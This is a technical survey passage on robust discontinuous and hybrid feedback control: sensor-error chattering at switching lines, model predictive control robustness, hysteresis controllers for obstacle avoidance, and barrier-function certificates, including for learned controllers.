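Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues show in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* that every memoryless controller has this weakness if it guides a vehicle around an obstacle from every starting point outside the obstacle. The same is true of a memoryless controller that brings every state to one of two separate targets, such as one for a robot arm that delivers parts to two places. The theorem requires no advanced topology, and the idea is easiest to see with two routes.

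1. Without errors, each state leads to the left route, the right route or either. Let M be the boundary where the two groups of states meet.
2. Suppose the true state x is near M. Choose a constant error e, shorter than ε, that puts the measured state x + e on the other side of M.
3. While e is constant, the true state moves with the velocity that belongs to the measured state. The measured state therefore follows an error-free trajectory and stays on its own side.
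4. As long as the two states are on opposite sides, the segment between them crosses M. Its length is less than ε, so the true state is within ε of M.
5. When the true state crosses M, choose a new error that again puts the measured state on the opposite side.

The errors can thus keep the vehicle near M for as long as it stays in the region considered. If that region leads to the obstacle, the vehicle crashes. Sanfelice and colleagues also cite a result by Hermes that arbitrarily small errors can reproduce any Filippov solution as closely as one likes. The real vehicle could therefore closely follow the Filippov solution that drives straight into the wall.

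Such errors have to follow the vehicle's movements. A constant error only shifts the switching line, and a shift of less than 0.5 is harmless. Independent random errors are rarely harmful either. Suppose each error is uniformly distributed between −0.05 and 0.05, and the controller measures 1,000 times per unit of time. Near the centre, the vehicle then steers left with probability (1 + 20y)/2, so its average lateral speed is 20y. The random errors soon move it off the centre line, and it then drifts farther away at this average speed. By a rough calculation, it leaves the zone where errors can change its steering after about 0.1 units of time, and about one run in 10,000 ends in a crash.

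In one simulation, Sanfelice and colleagues also generated the sensor errors with a second controller, designed to hold the vehicle in place. The vehicle followed a smooth rule that always moved it downhill on a landscape with a hill around the obstacle. Without noise, it reached its target from two starting points, but with these errors it ended up at a saddle point. An attacker who manipulates the sensor, or a systematic fault that depends on position, could have the same effect.

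### Sampling neither too fast nor too slowly

The zigzag requires the controller to react quickly. Suppose the vehicle holds each steering command for a time τ ≥ 2ε. The first reading can have the wrong sign only if the vehicle starts within ε of the centre. After one interval, the vehicle is at least ε from the centre on the side it steered towards, so all later readings have the correct sign and it passes the wall. If ε > τ/2 and the vehicle starts at τ/2, suitable sensor errors can keep it moving back and forth between τ/2 and −τ/2.

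At a lateral speed of 1 metre per second and with errors of up to 1 centimetre, each command must therefore last at least 20 milliseconds. A faster computer would make the vehicle more vulnerable to these errors unless the designer limited how often it changed commands.

Sontag gives a general theorem of this kind for asymptotically controllable plants. For any bounded set of starts and any ball around the target, the controllers from the 1997 construction tolerate measurement errors of up to κ times the shortest sampling interval, for some κ > 0, provided that no interval exceeds a certain length. If the reading were correct, V_α would fall by at least cτ over an interval of length τ, for some c > 0. An error e changes the values of V_α before and after the step by at most a constant times |e|, so V_α still falls if |e| is small compared with τ.

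The two requirements conflict near the target, because the sampling intervals must be short to bring the state closer but long to tolerate larger measurement errors. One remedy Sontag describes is to give the controller memory. The controller runs its own model of the plant, compares the predicted state with the measurements, and resets the model only when they differ substantially.

### When a smooth Lyapunov function exists

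Ledyaev and Sontag asked when a controller can tolerate errors of a fixed size no matter how fast it samples. As Sontag reports, they proved that such a controller exists if and only if the plant has a continuously differentiable control Lyapunov function V.

A smooth V helps because its gradient is almost the same at the true and measured states. An action that lowers V at the measured state therefore also lowers it at the true state, even if the controller would have chosen a very different action there. At a ridge in a nonsmooth V, the slope reverses from one side to the other, so an action chosen for the wrong side can raise V.

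For control-affine plants, a smooth V also gives a controller that is continuous everywhere except possibly at the target. So if a discontinuous controller for such a plant is robust in this sense, the jumps away from the target were unnecessary. Other plants can need them. Sontag's example is

x₁' = u₂u₃, x₂' = u₁u₃, x₃' = u₁u₂.

This plant can't produce a velocity whose first entry is zero and whose other two are nonzero, so it fails Brockett's condition and no continuous controller can stabilize it. But the squared distance from the origin is a smooth control Lyapunov function. If x₁ ≠ 0, for example, the actions u₁ = 0, u₂ = 1 and u₃ = −1 or +1, depending on the sign of x₁, move x₁ towards zero and leave the other two coordinates unchanged. A discontinuous controller can therefore stabilize the plant robustly.

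### Model predictive control with no robustness margin

Many industrial controllers are discontinuous even though no one designed a switching line into them. At every step, a model predictive control (MPC) controller measures the state, plans a sequence of N actions that minimizes the predicted cost subject to constraints, and applies only the first. The best plan can change abruptly with the state, and Teel notes in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control* that the resulting controller is frequently discontinuous.

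In this setting, holding each action for a full step doesn't guarantee any tolerance to errors. Grimm, Messina and colleagues gave examples in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003) and *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (2005). Their MPC controllers stabilize the target without disturbances, but arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the state away from it, even while the state stays well inside the region where the planner can find a plan. The examples have constraints on the state, or constraints on the end of the plan together with a short horizon. They also require both the controller and the optimal cost to be discontinuous. Linear plants with convex constraints don't have this problem.

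A simple cycle shows how the margin can be zero. Suppose the best plan from state A passes through state B, which lies exactly on the edge of the set of states from which a short route satisfies the constraints. An arbitrarily small disturbance can push the state past this edge, and the best remaining plan may then lead back to A. If so, repeated disturbances keep the state moving between A and B. A plan that passed slightly inside the edge would avoid this at a slightly higher cost.

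A discontinuous MPC controller can still be robust. Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, prove this for continuous plants and costs when the plan must end in a region around the target where the final cost is below some level and a known controller keeps lowering it. The state has no hard constraints, only a penalty for violating the desired limits. The proof considers what happens if the controller follows the old plan for one more step.

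1. After each step, the rest of the previous plan, extended by an action of the known controller, is a candidate for the next plan.
2. Without a disturbance, this candidate costs less than the previous plan.
3. The cost of a fixed sequence of actions varies continuously with the state, so a small disturbance raises it only slightly. The end of the candidate also stays in the required region.
4. The new best plan costs no more than the candidate, so the optimal cost still falls unless the state is already close to the target.

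The proof does not compare the best actions at neighbouring states, so it still holds when the controller jumps between them. Allan and colleagues give an example in which the controller and the optimal cost are both discontinuous but the guarantee holds. *Nonlinear model predictive control* (Rawlings, 2025) extends the result to machines with discrete actions, such as a car with five gears. The set of available actions need not be convex or connected, as long as it contains the action that keeps the system at the target.

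The third step fails under a hard constraint on the state, as in obstacle avoidance, because a small disturbance can make the old plan violate the constraint. Replacing the constraint with a penalty can preserve robust convergence to the target, but it doesn't rule out collisions.

### Networks that imitate a discontinuous controller

Planning can take too long for a fast machine, so engineers sometimes train a neural network to reproduce the planner's actions. Suppose the network's action is within η of the planner's at every state, and the plant's next state has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the action. The network then acts like the planner with an added disturbance of at most Lη. If the planner's stability guarantee tolerates disturbances up to δ, an η of δ/L is small enough to preserve it. If the guarantee tolerates no disturbance, no positive η is small enough to ensure that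 it carries over to the network.

A network with continuous output can't reach that accuracy at a jump, where its error is at least half the size of the jump. A network that chooses between the actions on either side of the jump, and only misplaces the switching line by a distance e, acts like the planner with a measurement error of that size, which a robust planner may tolerate. The planner may not choose an action halfway between the two at any nearby state, in which case that action can't be treated as the result of a small measurement error.

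Even a network that always outputs −1 or +1 can make dangerous errors. Suppose it imitates the switching rule at the wall perfectly, except that it confuses left and right in the strip where |y| < 0.001. It agrees with the rule at 99.9 per cent of positions between −1 and 1. But a vehicle that starts in the strip keeps steering back towards y = 0, and if it measures its position more than 1,000 times per unit of time, it stays in the strip until it hits the wall. Random sensor noise is unlikely to keep turning the vehicle back like this, but the network's error depends on the vehicle's position and recurs in every run. If the vehicle instead holds each command for at least 0.002 units of time, its first move takes it out of the strip, and it passes the wall safely.

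## Controllers with memory, and certificates for controllers that switch

A memoryless controller chooses a route afresh at every moment, so sensor errors can hold a vehicle near the line between two routes. A controller that stores its last choice can keep it when readings contradict it only slightly. Its action depends on the measured state and on a stored value q, called the mode, such as "left" or "right". Within each mode the action can vary continuously with the state, and only q has to jump. Control theorists call such a closed-loop system hybrid because it combines continuous motion with jumps.

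### Hysteresis at the wall

The wall example uses metres and seconds. Both routes are open only while |y| ≤ s − 1, where s is the remaining distance to the wall. At s = 1, both are open only from the exact centre, y = 0, so the controller must choose a side before then.

Suppose the sensors measure y and s with errors of up to 2 cm, and gusts can push the vehicle sideways until the choice is final. The following controller is safe from every start at s = 1.5.

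1. At the start, store "left" if the measured y is at least 0, and "right" otherwise.
2. Always steer fully towards the stored side.
3. Change "left" to "right" only if the measured y falls to −5 cm, and "right" to "left" only if it rises to 5 cm.
4. Lock the choice when the measured distance falls to 1.15 metres.

While the controller stores "left", the true y is above −7 cm, because otherwise the reading would have triggered a switch. When the choice locks, the true distance is at least 1.13 metres. The vehicle therefore reaches the wall at y ≥ 1.13 − 0.07 = 1.06 metres, at least 6 cm beyond the edge. The same holds for "right" by symmetry.

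The 5 cm threshold has to exceed the sensor error. When the controller switches to "right", the true y is at most −3 cm, and it can't switch back until the true y is at least 3 cm. The vehicle is steering away from that point, so only a gust can push it there. With a threshold of 1 cm, sensor errors alone could reverse the choice repeatedly. A larger threshold requires an earlier lock. At 5 cm, the measured distance at the lock must be at least 1.09 metres, which is the 1 metre needed from the centre, plus 7 cm for the offset and 2 cm for the error in s.

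The outcome still changes abruptly with the vehicle's position. In "left" mode, vehicles on either side of the −5 cm line pass the wall on different sides. But a vehicle that switches at this line doesn't switch back until it reaches +5 cm, so small errors can't hold it at either line.

### From one bit to general tasks

Sanfelice and colleagues turn this idea into a general design. Each mode q has a continuous controller that decreases a continuously differentiable Lyapunov function V_q. The system changes mode only when V_q exceeds the smallest of the modes' Lyapunov functions by a set factor. For a robot arm with two possible targets, at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), they use quadratic functions and a factor of 1.3. If V_q is the squared distance to the target, an arm moving along the line between the targets can switch from the left target to the right one only when it is about 0.07 to the right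 of the middle, and can switch back only when it is about 0.07 to the left. Around an obstacle, each V_q needs to be finite only on part of the free space, and each part can be contractible even though the whole free space is not.

A controller that stores one bit can turn a vehicle to a target heading from any starting heading, which no continuous memoryless controller can do. Montgomery and Sanfelice, in *Hybrid Control, Morse Theory and Ivan Kupka*, use the plant θ' = u with the target θ = 0. The first mode sets u = −sin θ, which works from every heading except π. The second turns the vehicle at a constant rate. If the controller enters the second mode when the measured heading is within 0.2 radians of π and leaves it once the heading is more than 0.4 radians away, sensor errors below 0.1 radians can't make it switch back and forth. Montgomery and Sanfelice extend the method to every compact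 connected manifold, such as the set of a satellite's orientations. One mode moves the state so that a suitable function decreases, and the other pushes the state past the points where the first would stop.

Memory can also help control the many plants that can't move in every direction. Goebel and Teel (2008), in *Direct Design of Robustly Asymptotically Stabilizing Hybrid Feedback*, prove that every asymptotically controllable plant has a stabilizing hybrid controller that tolerates measurement errors and applies a constant action in each mode, provided that the plant is continuous in the state and has unique trajectories under constant actions.

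1. From each starting state, choose a sequence of constant actions that brings the state closer to the target.
2. Nearby states follow almost the same path under these actions. Each constant action therefore works in a tube of states around its part of the path, and finitely many tubes cover any bounded shell around the target.
3. Make each tube a mode, and number the modes so that later parts of a path have higher numbers.
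4. Enter a mode only inside its tube, and leave it only when the state exits a slightly wider tube or reaches a tube with a higher number.

After the first switch, the mode number only rises, so the controller can't alternate between two modes. The gap between the narrow and wide tubes provides the hysteresis. The controller can tolerate errors without measuring slowly, which a sample-and-hold controller can't do. However, the tolerated error shrinks to zero near the target and any obstacle, and the number of modes can be infinite.

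Simpler designs exist for obstacle avoidance. *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space* (2019) presents a controller that switches, with hysteresis, between heading for the goal and going around a single ball-shaped obstacle. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (2021) extends this to several obstacles. The controller in *Hybrid Feedback Control for Global and Optimal Safe Navigation* (2024) guides a robot around a ball along the shortest path, and its command stays continuous in time even when it switches modes.

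### Controllers that use a clock

Coron, Praly and Teel (1995) name continuous controllers that vary periodically with time as the main alternative to discontinuous ones for getting around Brockett's obstruction. *Global asymptotic stabilization for controllable systems without drift* (Coron, 1992) established this approach for driftless plants.

The nonholonomic integrator shows how a clock helps. Let

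u₁ = −x₁ + x₃ cos t, u₂ = −x₂ − |x₃| sin t.

At every fixed time this is a Lipschitz function of the state. If x₃ is small, it changes slowly, and the point (x₁, x₂) settles into a nearly circular motion of radius |x₃|/√2. The motion is clockwise if x₃ is positive and anticlockwise if negative. In both cases the area the point sweeps out reduces |x₃| at a rate of about x₃²/2. The circle shrinks with |x₃|, and the state converges to the origin.

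But convergence is slow. Halving x₃ takes about 20 units of time from 0.1 and about 200 from 0.01. Replacing x₃ and |x₃| in the two formulas by 0.3√|x₃| and 0.3 sign(x₃)√|x₃| makes every halving take about 15 units. The controller is still continuous but no longer Lipschitz at x₃ = 0. For a large class of plants, *Design of Homogeneous Time-Varying Stabilizing Control Laws for Driftless Controllable Systems* constructs controllers of this kind, which converge exponentially and are smooth everywhere except at the origin.

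Giving the controller a clock does not help at the wall or in turning to one heading, just as it does not help around an obstacle, because the outcome still depends continuously on the starting state.

| Task | Continuous controller without memory | Continuous controller with a clock | Stored choice with hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park a wheeled cart at a point | Impossible | Possible | Possible |
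| Turn to one heading from every other | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Reach a goal from all around an obstacle | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |
| Pass the wall from every start at distance 1.5 | Impossible | Impossible | Possible |

Giving a controller memory or a clock does not help at a state where every action violates the barrier inequality, such as the north pole of the integrator's unit ball.

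### A barrier function for each mode

Memory also makes safety easier to certify. In the wall example, let

h_left = y + s − 1 and h_right = −y + s − 1.

Each function gives the distance by which the vehicle will clear the wall if it steers fully to that side. In "left" mode, y grows as fast as s falls, so h_left stays constant. Both functions are smooth and both controllers are constant, so the standard barrier theorem applies within each mode. At each switch, it is enough to check that the new mode's function is nonnegative.

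Matias and Silvestre (2025), in *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees*, use this structure to steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. They enclose the obstacle in a convex polytope, so the space outside is a union of half-spaces. At any time, the controller keeps the robot in one half-space and steers it to a target there. A half-space has no hole, so a locally Lipschitz controller can do this from every starting point in it.

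Suppose the polytope is the square with corners at (±1, ±1), the robot starts at (−3, 0) and the goal is (3, 0). The robot first stays in the half-space x ≤ −1 and moves along its border until it is above the square's upper edge. It then switches to the half-space y ≥ 1, moves past the right-hand edge, and switches to x ≥ 1, which contains the goal. At the start, the upper and lower routes are equally good, so the designer has to choose one or let the controller pick at random.

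The robot may switch only if the new half-space's barrier function exceeds the old one's by a hysteresis width σ and the old one is nonnegative. The new function is then at least σ, so the switch is safe. Each switch turns the active half-space further towards the goal, so no half-space is used twice and the robot can't circle forever. The method requires a plant whose actions can produce a velocity in every direction, possibly after a change of coordinates. Matias and Silvestre also tried a model predictive controller on the same kind of obstacle. It reached the goal too, but each plan took 0.2 seconds on average, and the controller had to act every 0.1 seconds.

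Aircraft and ships can't use this method directly because they have to keep moving forward. When such a vehicle heads straight at an obstacle, a small turn to either side doesn't change its closing speed to first order, so the filter can't use the usual barrier function to choose which way to turn. *Hybrid Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Multi-Agent Systems* (Haraldsen, Matouš and Pettersen, 2025) uses two barrier functions. One evaluates the vehicle's heading as if it were rotated left by an angle ϑ, and the other as if it were rotated right by the same angle. Each function has its own heading at which turning has no first-order effect, and the controller switches to the other function before the vehicle reaches that heading.

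An extra term ensures that satisfying either function keeps the vehicle safe, but it also makes the filter more cautious. In a head-on approach to a stationary obstacle, the added caution is 2 sin ϑ relative to the closing speed, or about 20 per cent for ϑ = 0.1 radians. Haraldsen and colleagues prove safety for several vehicles and moving obstacles, analyse what is possible when the turning rate is limited, and test the method in simulation.

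### Value functions with a kink

The larger of h_left and h_right is

V = |y| + s − 1,

the best clearance that the vehicle can still achieve. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes functions like this for general plants by solving a differential equation. In the wall example the equation is

∂V/∂s = max over |u| ≤ 1 of u ∂V/∂y.

Both sides equal 1 except at y = 0, where V has a kink. The best action is the sign of ∂V/∂y, so it jumps from −1 to +1 there, but V is continuous.

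More generally, V is Lipschitz whenever the plant is Lipschitz in the state and the time horizon is finite. The outcome of a fixed sequence of actions is then a Lipschitz function of the starting state. V is the best outcome over all sequences, and the maximum of functions with a common Lipschitz constant has the same constant. A neural network can therefore approximate V to any accuracy, even when no network with continuous output can be a safe controller. If the approximation is within 0.05 of V everywhere, every state where the approximation is at least 0.05 has a safe sequence of actions. However, solving the equation on a grid takes a lot of computation for plants with many state variables.

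V does not certify the memoryless switching rule for every kind of solution. Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortes (2024), in *Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets*, give a condition that allows both a discontinuous controller and a barrier function with kinks. The condition covers all Filippov solutions, including the one that drives straight at the wall. Along that solution, V falls at rate 1 and is zero at s = 1, so the condition correctly fails.

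The paper also shows that when the plant itself is discontinuous, for example because of dry friction, enforcing only the constraints active at the current state can be unsafe. The paper's own controller enforces all the constraints and is continuous wherever the plant is. The vehicle is a continuous plant, so this controller can't pass the wall from every start.

### Barrier functions and actions that jump

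Barrier functions can also be discontinuous. In *Discontinuous Barrier Functions for Piecewise Continuous Dynamics*, Jimenez Cortes, Thitsa and Coogan divide the state space into pieces, each with its own smooth function. Within each piece, the function must satisfy the usual inequality. At a border, the velocity must not carry the state from a piece where the function is positive into one where it is negative.

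The example system is x₁' = x₂, x₂' = x₃, x₃' = u, where x₂ must not exceed L + |x₁|. The input affects x₂ only through x₃, so the barrier function has to include the rate of change of this limit, and that rate jumps at x₁ = 0. The barrier function jumps up by 2|x₂| whichever way a trajectory crosses x₁ = 0. The theorem requires unique Filippov solutions, which the memoryless rule at the wall doesn't have.

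*Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions* (Garg, Usevitch and colleagues, 2023) keeps the barrier function smooth but lets the action vary almost arbitrarily over time, as long as it satisfies the barrier inequality with a margin. Its theorem requires that at every boundary state, some available action moves the state strictly inward. If the safe set is bounded, Artstein's construction then also gives a smooth safe controller. So the theorem covers no task in which safety alone forces the controller to jump, though it does cover a point robot in a walled room whose controller jumps between routes to reach the goal.

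Garg and colleagues also consider digital controllers, which check the inequality only when they measure the state. The safe set must shrink by a margin to allow for the time between measurements. For a unicycle robot that measures every 0.1 units of time, an older bound based on Lipschitz constants gives a margin of about 10⁴², which is too large to be useful. A bound based on the second derivative of h along trajectories reduces the margin to 0.013. Both bounds allow the action to change by any amount from one measurement to the next.

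### A learned barrier function with a classifier

Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, start from a condition that allows a discontinuous barrier function in discrete time. The function W is at most zero on the safe set, and some action must satisfy

W(x_{k+1}) ≤ γ(W(x_k), x_k),

where γ has the same sign as W. If W(x_k) ≤ 0, then W(x_{k+1}) ≤ 0 too, and neither function needs to be continuous. The least restrictive γ is a classifier that returns 0 at safe states and infinity at unsafe ones, because it demands nothing of the unsafe states.

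Learning from finite data reintroduces regularity. In two dimensions, the method divides the state space into triangles whose corners are sampled states. W is linear on each triangle and continuous across the borders, and γ multiplies W by a constant that can differ between triangles. The learned barrier function is therefore continuous, and only the classifier is discontinuous.

As in a grid check, the inequality must hold at each corner with a margin. The margin is bLc, where b bounds the slope of W, L is the plant's Lipschitz constant and c is the size of the triangle. For b = 1, L = 2 and c = 0.1, it is 0.2. The theorem also assumes a convex set of actions, because it averages the corner actions inside each triangle. At the wall, an average of left and right could be straight ahead. The optimization avoids this by using a single action per triangle, so the controller can jump at the borders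 between triangles. Strong and colleagues tested the method on two-dimensional systems, one without a control input and one linear, and these don't require such a jump.

| Certificate | What may jump | What must be regular |
|---|---|---|
| One barrier function per mode, as in Matias and Silvestre | Mode and action | Plant and each mode's controller locally Lipschitz |
| Hamilton–Jacobi value function | Best action | Plant and safety margin Lipschitz in the state |
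| Alyaseen and colleagues (2024) | Plant and controller | Barrier function Lipschitz, plant continuous on each piece |
| Jimenez Cortes and colleagues | Plant, controller and barrier function | Smooth pieces and borders, unique Filippov solutions |
| Garg and colleagues | Action | Barrier function continuously differentiable, plant Lipschitz, actions in a convex polytope |
| Strong and colleagues | Classifier, and action between triangles | Barrier function continuous, Lipschitz constant of the plant known, actions in a convex set |

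### Which learned controllers store their choice

A recurrent neural network has memory in the form of numbers that it updates at every step. To remove the crash band, this memory has to include a value that can jump. If the updates are continuous and the memory starts with the same values in every run, the vehicle's position at the wall still depends continuously on its starting position, so the band remains.

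Most of the learned controllers that can jump choose again at every step.

| Controller | What it stores | Evidence from 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' mixture policy | Nothing | Safe in tests from selected starts, no proof |
| ShardNet | Nothing | Proof for each step if the safe set is verified |
| Locally repaired controller | Nothing, since the region determines the network | Proof that includes steps between regions |
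| Diffusion or flow-matching policy | The rest of the current action sequence | Lower bound by Soh and Lim on the share of forbidden actions |

Diffusion policies often generate a short sequence of actions and execute part of it before sampling a new one. A policy that acts ten times per second and executes eight actions keeps each choice for 0.8 seconds. If the vehicle starts at the centre, 1.5 metres from the wall, a sequence to the left brings it to y = 0.8 with 0.7 metres left before the wall. If the next sequence goes right, the vehicle hits the wall at y = 0.1. The policy is safe only if it never samples "right" in that position, or if it keeps its first choice until it has passed the wall.

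A shield is a table that lists the safe actions for each cell in a grid of states and blocks all other actions. Engineers compute it by working backwards from the unsafe cells and removing every action that could lead to a cell with no safe action left. This method doesn't require a continuous controller, but it must account for every cell the plant could reach next, which usually requires a bound on how fast the plant can move.

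With exact measurements, a shield can avoid the wall without memory. It allows both directions until V reaches zero, then only the one that keeps V from falling. But this leaves the decision to the last moment, when a small measurement error can cause a crash. If the vehicle is at y = 0.01 when s = 1 and the sensor reports −0.01, the shield allows only steering right, and the vehicle hits the wall at y = −0.99. A shield that also stores the chosen side and blocks changes of side below a measured distance of 1.15 metres avoids this for errors of up to 2 cm.

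Adding hysteresis to a mixture policy is simple. The controller keeps its current command until the other command's weight is larger by a margin m. If the difference between the weights changes by at most 10 per metre, a sensor error of 2 cm changes it by at most 0.2, so errors alone can't cause repeated switching when m is above 0.2. The designer still has to lock the choice before one of the routes closes.

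Alternatively, the designer can train a separate continuous network for each side and let hysteresis choose between them. With the 5 cm threshold, the "left" network has to be safe only for y above −7 cm until the choice locks, and after that only for the states it can still reach. It never has to switch sides, so it doesn't need a large Lipschitz constant. A verifier can check each network with a grid or reachable sets, as for any continuous controller, and then check the switching rule separately.
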